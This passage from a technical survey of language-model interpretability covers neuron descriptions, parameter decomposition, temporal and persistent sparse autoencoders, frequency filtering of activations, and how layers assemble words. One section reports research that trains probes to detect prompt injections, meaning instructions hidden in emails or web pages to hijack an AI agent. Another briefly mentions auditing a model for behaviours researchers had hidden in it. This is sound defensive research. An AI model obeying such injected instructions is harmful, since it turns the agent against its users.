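Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied what each neuron adds to the stream instead of what activates it. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

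The John neuron shows how much depends on this choice. The texts that activate it seem arbitrary and include both password cracking and the New Testament, but its output is the same name each time. Both descriptions are accurate, and the description of its output is more useful for explaining what the model writes. However, it does not explain how the incoming weights detect two unrelated contexts.

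*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a 2026 study of several language models, reached the older conclusion by examining which inputs activate neurons. Even the neurons most important for a given concept consistently responded to others too. However, different concepts tended to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap. This is compatible with the results of Tigges and colleagues if one concept produces most of a neuron's strong activations and the others produce mostly weaker ones.

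Neurons can be useful whether or not this is settled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by their descriptions and outputs, with no extra training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in a model.

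### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay drew both enthusiasm and sharp criticism. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which also covers the objections, Cammarata now thinks the famous cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks the underlying problems remain as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay would give readers outside the field an unrealistic idea of it.

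It is fair to call the 90% figure a hunch, but the word fits the retrained image models and the ablations that followed in November less well. Hilton's and Cammarata's numbers can both be right. Someone could know what each of several hundred thousand neurons responds to and still be far from knowing how they combine to write a legal argument.

The connections between neurons are also hard to interpret. One neuron's direct influence on a later one depends on the dot product between the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. Since all neurons share one stream, this is almost never exactly zero, even for unrelated neurons. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Their argument is about learned features, but it applies equally to neurons. Even perfectly understood units can have large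 connections that the model never uses, because the two units are never active together. A wiring diagram based on the weights alone would include these unused connections.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but raises a different objection, about the text researchers test on. One purpose of interpretability, testingthewaters argues, was to anticipate unexpected behavior, so the choice of prompts matters. An average over ordinary text gives little weight to the rare inputs on which a model might do something dangerous. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the findings apply to those labs' closed models, though some probably do.

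### Taking the matrices apart

When single neurons are the wrong unit, groups of neurons may be better. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, by Shafran, Geiger and Geva, builds features from combinations of neurons. Another approach divides up the weights themselves, ignoring the boundaries between neurons. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) call their version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

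It starts by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix that maps a vector x to (v · x)u. It reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u, much like a neuron without the nonlinear function. The remainder Δ makes the parts add up exactly to the original matrix, and training pushes Δ to be small. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can handle directions in superposition.

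Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, and most would be meaningless. Braun and colleagues look for one in which the model needs only a few parts at a time. For example, when the text is about the color of the sky, removing the weights that store the capital of France should not hurt the model's performance.

To find out which parts are removable, they train a second network that gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A g of 1 means that the part has to stay. A g of 0 means that it should be possible to remove the part wholly or partly without changing the output. The method then draws a multiplier m for each part from the range between g and 1, rebuilds the matrix with those multipliers, and runs the model:

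W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If the output changes, training adjusts the parts and their importances to reduce the change. It also penalizes high importances, with a further penalty for parts that are important on many tokens. Without these penalties, training could keep the output from changing by giving every part high importance.

Some of the multipliers are random. Others come from an optimizer that searches for the combination that damages the output most, which is why the method's name includes "adversarial".

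### Why the combination matters

The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it at once. Suppose part A adds 3 to the score of "are" and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither would count as important under the usual test. Removing only one changes the score by 3, so both must count as important in VPD.

The same thing can happen with many small effects. Imagine a hundred parts outside a circuit, half of which raise a score by 0.01 each and half of which lower it by 0.01 each. Removing all of them leaves the score unchanged, and removing a random selection changes it little because the effects mostly cancel out. But an optimizer can remove just the fifty that raise the score, which lowers it by 0.5.

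This affects how to interpret circuits found by other methods. Arora and colleagues set all the neurons outside their 200-neuron circuit to average values together, which tests only one of a vast number of possible combinations. Tigges and colleagues likewise removed the weakest activations together. These results show that the model can do without everything outside the circuit at once, given how the effects balance out, but individual neurons there may still matter. A circuit that had to survive adversarial ablation would probably be larger.

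Which test is better depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to edit a model should care about A and B, because changing one of them would upset the balance. But the adversary can also produce half-removed combinations that are unlike anything the model computes on real text, and failures on those may not matter in practice.

### A small model in ten thousand parts

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text. According to Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, VPD split the model's 24 matrices into only about 10,000 parts. The parts were often important in recognizable grammatical contexts or in text about particular subjects.

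Transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate MLPs. VPD gave a better balance than transcoders between using few parts and reproducing the model's output. Its parts were about as easy to interpret and less prone to feature splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several narrower dictionary entries.

Unlike those tools, VPD works on attention in the same way as on MLPs. In this model, it found pairs of query and key parts that make a token attend to the previous token, and other pairs that route information at syntactic boundaries. Each pair was spread across several heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only a fragment of it.

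In the most direct test, the researchers edited a component that recognized the eyes of emoticons such as ";)" and ":(". They replaced its output with the vector that raises the score of the letter "o", and the model then predicted shocked faces for all emoticons, without any training. The side effects on other text were small and similar to those of ordinary fine-tuning, though fine-tuning still did somewhat better.

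For "the princess lost her crown", a graph of the model parts that help predict "her" has two main paths. One carries something like "female" forward from "princess" through attention. The other starts at "lost" and raises the probability of object pronouns, including "her". The second path helps even though "her" is possessive here, because the possessive and the object pronoun are the same token. The prediction looks more like the result of two rough tendencies that happen to agree than of a grammatical rule.

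All of this comes from one very small model. The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and Goodfire expects that the technique will need further changes to scale. The edit is good evidence that one part behaves as described, but weaker evidence that the other 10,000 do.

### Where a model needs to compress

The number of parts is also relevant to superposition. Linsefors, who contributed to the VPD work, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. This claim covers only well-trained models that use close to their full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

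One reason is that the stream needs compression more. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each all read from and write to the same 4,096 dimensions. Another reason is that there would be too much interference if features overlapped in the neurons as well as in the stream. Linsefors thinks that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved, but a model might find a more efficient way to correct them than anyone has thought of.

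The remaining, empirical reason is that VPD found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If each neuron took part in many separate mechanisms, VPD should have found more parts than neurons, which the method allows. But VPD penalizes using many parts, which could make it merge distinct mechanisms, and the evidence again comes from the one small model.

Language models store far more facts than they have neurons. Choosing one answer out of F possibilities takes log₂F bits, so storing F facts takes at least on the order of F log F bits. Language models come close to this limit, needing roughly F log F parameters. For a million facts, each with a million possible answers, that is 20 bits per fact. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, so even at one bit per weight it could store about 600 such facts.

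*MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an MLP can reach this rate. The paper gives a formula that writes a set of facts directly into the weights, without training, and a transformer block can then recall them. A Hebbian memory is a classic kind of memory that adds up one simple matrix for each pair of cue and answer, so all the facts share the same weights. The construction shows one way a model could store facts, but trained models may do it differently.

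Neurons can be meaningful even when facts share weights. A hundred neurons, taken five at a time, allow about 75 million combinations, and each neuron could still stand for something broad, such as "John" or "ancient text". Shone and Dunlap found something like this. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Such storage is distributed but not an arbitrary mixture, which is the distinction Linsefors and Cammarata care about.

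### Single weights

The smallest possible unit is a single weight, one number in a matrix, but in an ordinary model there is little reason to expect one weight to mean anything. Each incoming weight connects a neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream. Those coordinates are largely arbitrary, because rotating the stream and all the matrices that use it would change nearly every weight but hardly change the model's behavior. A neuron can therefore have a clear function even if none of its individual weights does.

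Researchers train weight-sparse transformers with almost all weights forced to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that, for simple tasks, these models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar loss.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested the surviving weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python function that describes those tokens. For one weight in a model of Python code, the function returned true for the tokens "import" and "from". Restoring the weight at only those tokens undid all the damage from zeroing it, and restoring it everywhere else undid none.

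A weight passed if the function accounted for at least 75% of the damage in this way, its opposite accounted for at most 25%, and the function was true for no more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test required a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
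| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. On the text used to write the descriptions, the dense models reached more than half the rate of the weaker sparse model, but most of their descriptions fit that sample rather than the weight. The rates vary by up to about 30 percentage points at the standard threshold, depending on which language model writes the functions, but the four models ranked in the same order with every function-writing model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried.

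Part of the gap may exist because few weights in the dense models changed the loss by as much as 0.0001, which left less for a description to explain. The functions also use only nearby tokens, so they can express "the previous word ends in -ed" but not "this passage is about a person". A weight with a clear role in meaning would therefore count as a failure.

In the sparse Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero incoming weights. The descriptions of those weights are more specific, with separate descriptions for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

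## Separating word, sentence and document information in the same activations

Part of speech changes with almost every word, but a document can stay on one topic for thousands of words. A number in the residual stream that helps represent part of speech should change quickly from token to token, while one that helps represent the topic should change slowly. *Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) used this difference to separate the scales. It treated the values of each coordinate of a model's vectors along the text as a signal, like a sound recording, and filtered out changes that were too fast or too slow for the scale being studied.

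### Splitting a signal into slow and fast parts

Suppose one coordinate takes the values 3, 1, 3, 1, 7, 5, 7, 5 over eight tokens. Replacing each pair of values with its average keeps the slow change, and subtracting the averages leaves the fast one:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Slow part | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
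| Fast part | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The slow part changes once, in the middle, as it might if the text changed subject. The fast part changes at every token, as it might if two kinds of word alternated. The two parts add up to the original values.

Pairs are a crude choice, because the result depends on where the first pair starts. Tamkin and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool in audio coding and compression, which rewrites N values as a sum of N waves. The weight of wave k is

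f_k = sum over n from 0 to N−1 of x_n × cos(π(n + ½)k / N)

where x_n is the value at token n. Wave k completes k/2 cycles over the whole text, so waves with a low k rise and fall slowly. Wave 0 is flat, and its weight is just the sum of all the values. To keep one band of waves, set the other weights to zero and add the remaining waves back together:

x_n = f_0 / N + (2/N) × sum over k from 1 to N−1 of f_k × cos(π(n + ½)k / N)

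Tamkin and colleagues divided the waves for a 512-token text into five bands by period, the number of tokens a wave takes to complete one cycle.

| Band | Waves (k) | Example of scale | Period in the paper | Period from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | word | 1–2 | 2–8 |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | clause | 2–8 | 8–30 |
| Mid | 9–33 | sentence | 8–32 | 31–114 |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | paragraph | 32–256 | 128–512 |
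| Low | 0–1 | document | 256 or more | 1,024 or more |

The periods given in the paper appear to be about a quarter of the correct length. A wave that completes k/2 cycles in 512 tokens has a period of 1,024/k tokens, which is 128 for k = 8, while the paper gives 32. This doesn't affect the experiments, because the wave numbers define the bands. The band labels still make sense if they refer to half a period, the distance from a peak to the next trough. For the sentence band, that is about 16 to 57 tokens.

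Single coordinates of the stream are largely arbitrary, but this also doesn't affect the filtering. The same filter acts on every coordinate, so rotating the vectors before filtering gives the same result as rotating them afterwards.

### What the bands of BERT contain

Tamkin and colleagues tested the bands on BERT, a 2018 Google model that learned from general text by filling in hidden words. They filtered its vectors, then trained probes to read three properties from the filtered vector at a single token:

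- The high band was the best band for part of speech, though the unfiltered vectors did better still. Some parts of speech come in runs, such as strings of numbers, so slower changes help too.
- The middle band was best for dialogue acts, such as whether an utterance in a phone call is an apology or a hedge. It did about as well as the unfiltered vectors.
- The low band was best for topic, meaning which of 20 online newsgroups a message came from. It did much better than the unfiltered vectors.

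The low band keeps only two waves, so the filtered vector at every token is the average over the whole text plus a gentle slope. A topic probe on that vector draws on the vectors of up to 512 tokens, while a probe on an unfiltered vector draws on only one. The topic probe's success therefore shows that the topic is easy to read from the average, but not that any single token's original vector contained it as clearly.

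In a second experiment, Tamkin and colleagues built the filters into the model. Their "prism layer" divides the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vectors into five groups and lets each group vary only within one band. They trained BERT with this layer for another 50,000 steps on its usual task, and gave an unmodified BERT the same extra training.

| Probe | BERT | BERT with prism layer |
|---|---|---|
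| Topic | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Dialogue acts | 47.1% | 54.0% |
| Part of speech | 95.9% | 94.4% |

The model with the prism layer also did better when the researchers hid 100 tokens in a row, so that it had to guess them from distant text.

These gains may have come from BERT learning during training to put information about each scale in the right group. But the layer also gives every position an average over the whole document, which would help a topic probe even without training. The low band of ordinary BERT, which also beat 32.2%, would be a fairer baseline for the 51.0%.

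### The problem with later tokens

Each weight in the cosine transform is a sum over the whole text, so changing token 400 changes the filtered vector at token 10. BERT's vector at token 10 can already depend on token 400 because BERT reads in both directions. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 or Llama, a token's vector cannot depend on later tokens, so filtering the activations adds information from later in the text. A prism layer inside such a model would reveal the tokens it is supposed to predict.

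The transform can still be used on text that a model has already read. *FreqKV* (2025) uses it to compress the keys and values that a model stores for attention, on the grounds that most of the energy in text signals is in the low frequencies.

Diffusion language models also avoid the problem, because they fill in tokens in any order and can see both sides of each gap. In *FourierSampler*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each token's final vector came from the slower half of the waves. Conjunctions, prepositions and adverbs had the largest share from slow waves, and nouns had the smallest. They then made the models fill in the slow tokens first, on the theory that these provide the structure. This raised LLaDA1.5-8B's score on a set of short programming problems from 42.0 to 50.6 when it worked in blocks of 64 tokens. However, the same model scored 49.8 without the method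 in blocks of 32, so most of the gain only makes up for the harm done by larger blocks.

For left-to-right models, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders. A standard sparse autoencoder encodes each token separately, and its training does not reward features for staying active from one token to the next. Many of its features respond to details such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence.

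### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the dictionary for "high-level" features and train these to stay similar across neighbouring tokens. The loss has three parts:

loss = error using only the high-level features + error using all features + contrastive loss

The first part makes the high-level features explain as much as they can alone, which leaves the other 80% to supply the remaining detail. The contrastive loss uses a batch of N pairs of adjacent tokens from different texts. If z_i is the list of high-level activations at the second token of pair i, y_i is the list at the first token, and s is cosine similarity, pair i contributes

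−log [ exp(s(z_i, y_i)) / sum over all j of exp(s(z_i, y_j)) ]

along with a matching term in which y_i is compared with every z_j. Simply rewarding similarity would not be enough, because features that never changed would score perfectly. The denominator prevents this by penalizing similarity to tokens from other texts.

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2-2B, two models trained on general text, and compared these SAEs with two standard designs. BatchTopK keeps the strongest activations in each batch, about 20 per token, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance in Gemma's activations, against 75 to 76% for the others, so the extra requirement barely reduced the variance explained.

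The researchers measured smoothness by taking each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations, so a lower score means a smoother feature. In Gemma, the Temporal SAE's high-level features scored 0.10 and the rest 0.15, while the corresponding groups in the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.15 and 0.12. In Pythia, the Temporal SAE's high-level features scored 0.09 and the rest 0.17. A later team that trained its own Temporal SAEs also found that the high-level features were smoother in Gemma, but in Pythia they scored 0.18 and the rest 0.11. The separation may therefore depend on details of training.

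Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the smooth features had recognizable content, using exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. Probes on Temporal SAE features were better than probes on the standard SAEs at identifying the exam subject and question a token came from, and about as good at identifying its part of speech. In a text that spliced together a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, different features activated for each part. Some stayed active after their part had ended, possibly because the model was still carrying information about it.

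The result depends on which tokens count as "near" in training. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so, instead of the one just before it, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 percentage points and accuracy on part of speech fell by 10. When they replaced the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on changes between neighbours, accuracy fell by 7 points for the subject and 10 for the question.

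### Persistent SAEs

A Temporal SAE has only two groups of features, whose sizes the researchers choose in advance. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), each feature has a timescale that is learned during training.

They first checked whether the features of standard SAEs persist by measuring how strongly later activations still pointed in a feature's direction after it became active. In ordinary documents this signal faded roughly as 1/τ^0.32, where τ is the number of tokens since the feature was active, and in text made of sentences from unrelated documents it faded as about 1/τ^0.9. At those rates, about 14% of the signal at the next token would be left after 512 tokens in ordinary documents, and less than half a percent in the shuffled text. So the persistence depends on the document staying coherent, not just on neighbouring words being related.

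A Persistent SAE gives each feature j a running state h:

h_j(t) = λ_j × h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) × a_j(t)

Here a_j(t) is the feature's new activation at token t, and λ_j is a number between 0 and 0.999 that the autoencoder learns. The decoder reconstructs the model's activations from the states. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 at one token and 0 afterwards. With λ = 0.1, its state is 9, then 0.9, then 0.09. With λ = 0.9, it is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. Training raises a feature's λ if its past activations help to reconstruct the model's activations at later tokens. The state depends only on the present and past tokens, so it avoids the cosine transform's problem with later tokens.

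Luo and colleagues used the same two language models as Bhalla and colleagues. The Persistent SAE explained 93% of the variance in Pythia and 73% in Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for BatchTopK. The Persistent SAE's decoder can use more values than BatchTopK's, because around 560 features have a nonzero state at any one time in Gemma. When the researchers limited it to the 20 largest values, it explained 69% of the variance in Gemma, compared with 72% for BatchTopK.

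Most features were fast. In Pythia-160M the median λ was 0.125, so only an eighth of the median feature's state carries over to the next token. The median was higher in larger models and reached 0.338 in Pythia-12B. The median barely depended on the starting values of λ or on the length of the training texts.

Luo and colleagues call a feature fast if its λ is in the lowest half and slow if its λ is in the top 1%. Fast features respond to text like the phrase "all of", the abbreviation for a US patent number or a database command. Slow ones respond to subjects such as cosmology, ethnic conflict or population studies of cancer. A language model given a short description of each feature was better at predicting when the fast ones would be active (it scored 0.89 for fast features in Gemma and 0.79 for slow ones).

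After adjusting for how common each type of word is, faster features are also active more often on nouns, and slower features on punctuation and conjunctions. This agrees with what He and colleagues found in diffusion models using a quite different method. A slow feature that is active at a comma is not necessarily about commas, because punctuation marks are convenient places for a model to gather information about the text so far.

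### What slow features track

To test whether slow features track the subject of a text, Luo and colleagues joined passages from MMLU questions on different subjects and trained probes to name the current subject at each token. A score of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma:

| Features given to the probe | 1% of features | All features |
|---|---|---|
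| BatchTopK, random order | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK with a running average (λ = 0.9), random order | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of features contain nearly all the information about the subject that the probe could find in the full set, and Luo and colleagues identified them without subject labels. Learning a λ for each feature of an already trained BatchTopK SAE produced a slowest 1% that scored only about 0.55, so the autoencoder has to learn the features and their timescales together.

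However, the best score in the table comes from a running average of ordinary features. That average reconstructs activations poorly, explaining at most a third of the variance, but it tracks the subject better than the full Persistent SAE does. Much of the information about the subject seems to be spread thinly over many tokens, and any method that pools them can recover it. In one spliced text, the average similarity between states of the slow features was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. The difference was only 0.03 for the new activations of the same features, so most of the separation between subjects comes from the averaging, as with BERT's low band.

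The running average can't explain persistence over long distances, though. Luo and colleagues also studied prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page to hijack an AI agent that reads it. They had Gemma read records of another model's work as an agent, trained probes to detect an injection at the point where it ended, and then tested the same probes up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast features and standard SAEs performed best at first but fell towards chance, while slow features kept more of the signal.

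The cosmology feature, one of the slower features in Gemma, has a λ of 0.918. A state with that λ halves about every 8 tokens, so after 350 tokens about one ten-trillionth of it is left. The important features must therefore become active repeatedly after the injection, unless their λ is much closer to the limit of 0.999. If they do reactivate, the memory is in Gemma's own activations, which its attention heads can refresh from earlier tokens, and the autoencoder only makes it easier to see. Luo and colleagues expect both the decaying state and the renewed activity to contribute.

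### Prediction and pooling

Two other methods separate the scales without giving features a timescale. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, split each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a "novel" part that they do not:

activation at token t = predictable part + novel part

An attention layer predicts part of each token's activation from those of earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder encodes the rest. In two language models, the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one, whereas 500 random directions would account for about 22% in a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma-2-2B.

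Lubana and colleagues then used a Fourier transform, a close relative of the cosine transform, to split Gemma's activations into a slow half and a fast half with equal energy. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the novel part scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, which supports the criticism that they favor fast information. In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, the predictable part stayed similar across tokens within an event and changed when a new event began.

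The method also seemed to find the right reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. This result is harder to interpret because a left-to-right model has not yet seen "the boat" when it processes "man".

Lubana and colleagues found that the method explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as BatchTopK. But when Luo and colleagues trained their own version on about half as much text, it explained 62% in Gemma, against 73% for BatchTopK. Its attention layer needed about a billion parameters, while the Persistent SAE adds only one number per feature. When Lubana and colleagues tested a late layer of a Llama model, the predictable part no longer dominated, so the balance between the two parts may change with depth.

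The second method, from *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), trains sparse autoencoders on the mean activations of Qwen3.5-9B over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Taking the mean is equivalent to keeping only wave 0 of each chunk's cosine transform. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the mean it receives. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the mean of a neighbouring chunk that the model processed separately, so a detail that appears in only one of the chunks helps little with the prediction.

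In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features represented a stable concept that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK's. Cross-Chunk was best at matching two passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the right passage among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a Temporal SAE.

The methods differed most clearly in detecting backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. Writers often signal backtracking with words like "wait", but they can also just say that a plan won't work and switch to another. When Wang and colleagues removed such cue words, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the cases, while the two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. With the cue words left in, the Temporal SAE had the best detection rate across the kinds of reasoning they tested.

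Because pooling produces one code for each chunk of 128 tokens, we can't tell from the code which token a feature came from. The chunks also have a fixed length, so they cut across sentences and paragraphs. Wang and colleagues cite other recent versions that use more natural units, such as one turn of a conversation or one step of a chain of reasoning.

### Evidence from interventions

Nearly all of these results are about what information researchers can read from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. It might instead predict the next word by attending directly to earlier words on the same topic.

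Steering experiments provide some evidence. Bhalla and colleagues added the directions of 30 features to Gemma's activations. The high-level features changed the subject of its writing and kept the text more coherent than features from other SAEs did. Standard features often made the model repeat a word. In the prompt-injection study, Luo and colleagues asked Gemma whether the record it had just read contained an attack. Adding a direction built from slow features pushed its answer towards "yes" at every distance they tried, while directions from standard SAEs had small or negative effects.

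As with Hewitt's steering vectors, these effects do not show that Gemma normally uses the directions. Removing the directions would be a better test. If Gemma relies on the slow features for information about the topic, removing them should worsen its predictions that depend on the topic but leave local grammar mostly intact.

Lubana and colleagues came closer with a form of patching. They gave Gemma a long sequence made from nine everyday words, linked in a hidden network so that each word could be followed only by one of its neighbours. The model gradually learned which words could follow which, and the predictable part of its activations formed a map of the network. The researchers then replaced the current word's position on the map with that of another word. For four of the nine words, the model's predictions shifted to the new word's neighbours, as expected if it uses the map. The same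 replacement did not work with the novel part of the activations or with standard SAEs.

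## How successive layers build words, phrases and meaning from tokens

A model's vectors differ from token to token, and they also change with depth because every layer adds to the stream. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that language models work in four stages: the first layers join tokens into words and names, the next build features of the context, later layers turn those features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice. Later experiments support the first stage well, but the middle stages are less orderly than this list suggests.

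### Joining the pieces of a word

Tokenizers often cut words into pieces that mean little on their own. One model received "Libertarian" as "Libert" and "arian", but had neurons that responded to the whole word. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) attributes the term "detokenization" to the 2022 work that found those neurons.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out where Llama 2 7B, a Meta model trained on general text, builds words from tokens. They took 8,933 English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them artificially, so that they could compare each split with the whole word. They scored each split by the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the vector at its last piece and the vector for the whole word. For splits in the top fifth by this score, the model's most likely next token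 matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time, against 24% in the bottom fifth. The split "Ad" + "vanced" works well, but after "Advance" + "d" the model continues with "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, they paired successful splits with failed ones. For example, "Po" + "or" scores 0.91, while "err" + "or" scores 0.48. Both end in "or", so any difference at the last piece must come from the first piece, through attention. They replaced one component's output at "or" in the failed run with its output from the successful run, and measured how far this moved the final vector towards "poor". Over about 6,400 such pairs, replacing the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap. Replacing anything earlier had no effect.

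In other pairs, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", the first pieces match and the last ones differ. In these pairs, replacing the same attention output closed 1% of the gap, while replacing the second layer's MLP output closed 53%. So attention brings information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last piece.

Attention supplies only a hint of the whole word. Three heads supply most of that hint, and the vectors they write have an average cosine of only 0.053 with the word's stored vector. When Busigin and Pinter gradually raised the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength, the score rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, which they take as evidence against the MLP looking up the word in a table. Kaplan and colleagues, in *From Tokens to Words* (2024), had described MLPs as retrieving words from an "inner lexicon", but they meant a soft one that combines several vectors,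 so the two accounts may differ less than they seem to.

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, but at different depths. They took 1 to 5 layers in models that use RoPE, a relative position scheme, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does. Longer words also take more layers. In Llama 2 7B, words split into six pieces needed about four more layers than words split into two. The pieces in between passed information along to the last one.

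These experiments provide no direct evidence about words that the tokenizer always splits, whose pieces most need joining. Kaplan and colleagues studied such words by copying the vector at a word's last piece into a prompt that gets the model to express the vector in words. With vectors from the early to middle layers, they could often recover the whole word.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht and colleagues found that at the end of a multi-token word or name, information about the preceding tokens fades within the early layers. This does not happen after single-token words. The fading is a sign that the model has joined the tokens into one unit, after which it would no longer need them separately. Layers can only add to the stream, so they "erase" information by adding a vector that cancels it or makes it hard to read. Feucht and colleagues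 used this effect to search for other units and found "hydroxyl" and "all that apply", but also many scraps of computer code.

### Removing and reordering layers

Lad and colleagues tested the order of the stages by deleting single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models and by swapping neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy. The main exception was deleting the first layer, which left the models almost unable to predict the next token. Swapping the last two layers also ruined Pythia's predictions, though not GPT-2's.

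Swapping two middle layers did even less damage than deleting one. This is hard to reconcile with a strict sequence, in which each layer needs the finished output of the one before it and swapping two should do a lot of harm. Lad and colleagues suspect that many short paths run through the network in parallel, so losing one matters little. They also warn that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, so the model may process a particular kind of token differently.

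### Content that is less tied to wording

In multilingual models, sentences and their translations have more similar vectors in the middle layers than near the input or output. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this for English and Polish in OLMo-3-7B by testing how well a sentence's nearest neighbours in one language predict those of its translation.

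Vectors from two languages can have the same neighbours but use different directions. Rotating a map of a city keeps every distance on it the same, but "up" no longer means north. Similarly, a probe trained on English vectors could fail on Polish ones even if the two sets have the same shape. The vectors also keep information about which language the text is in, which the model needs to continue in that language.

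*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran a comparable test with patterns instead of languages. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" share the pattern ABBA but no words. The researchers trained probes on one vocabulary to identify the pattern from what each layer adds to the stream, then tested them on the other. The probes transferred best in the middle layers, and the words themselves became harder to identify at about the same depth. Most of this work used Qwen3 models.

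They also ranked the attention heads of Gemma3-12B by a statistical measure of whether each one mainly combines information or passes it on. Reasoning accuracy fell most when they removed the heads that combine the most information, and least when they removed those that mostly pass it on. This is evidence that the combining heads matter for reasoning, but it does not show that these heads carry the patterns the probes found.

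Lad and colleagues could delete a middle layer with little harm to a model's predictions. But they removed only one layer at a time and tested ordinary text, much of which a model can predict without several steps of reasoning.

### Turning content back into tokens

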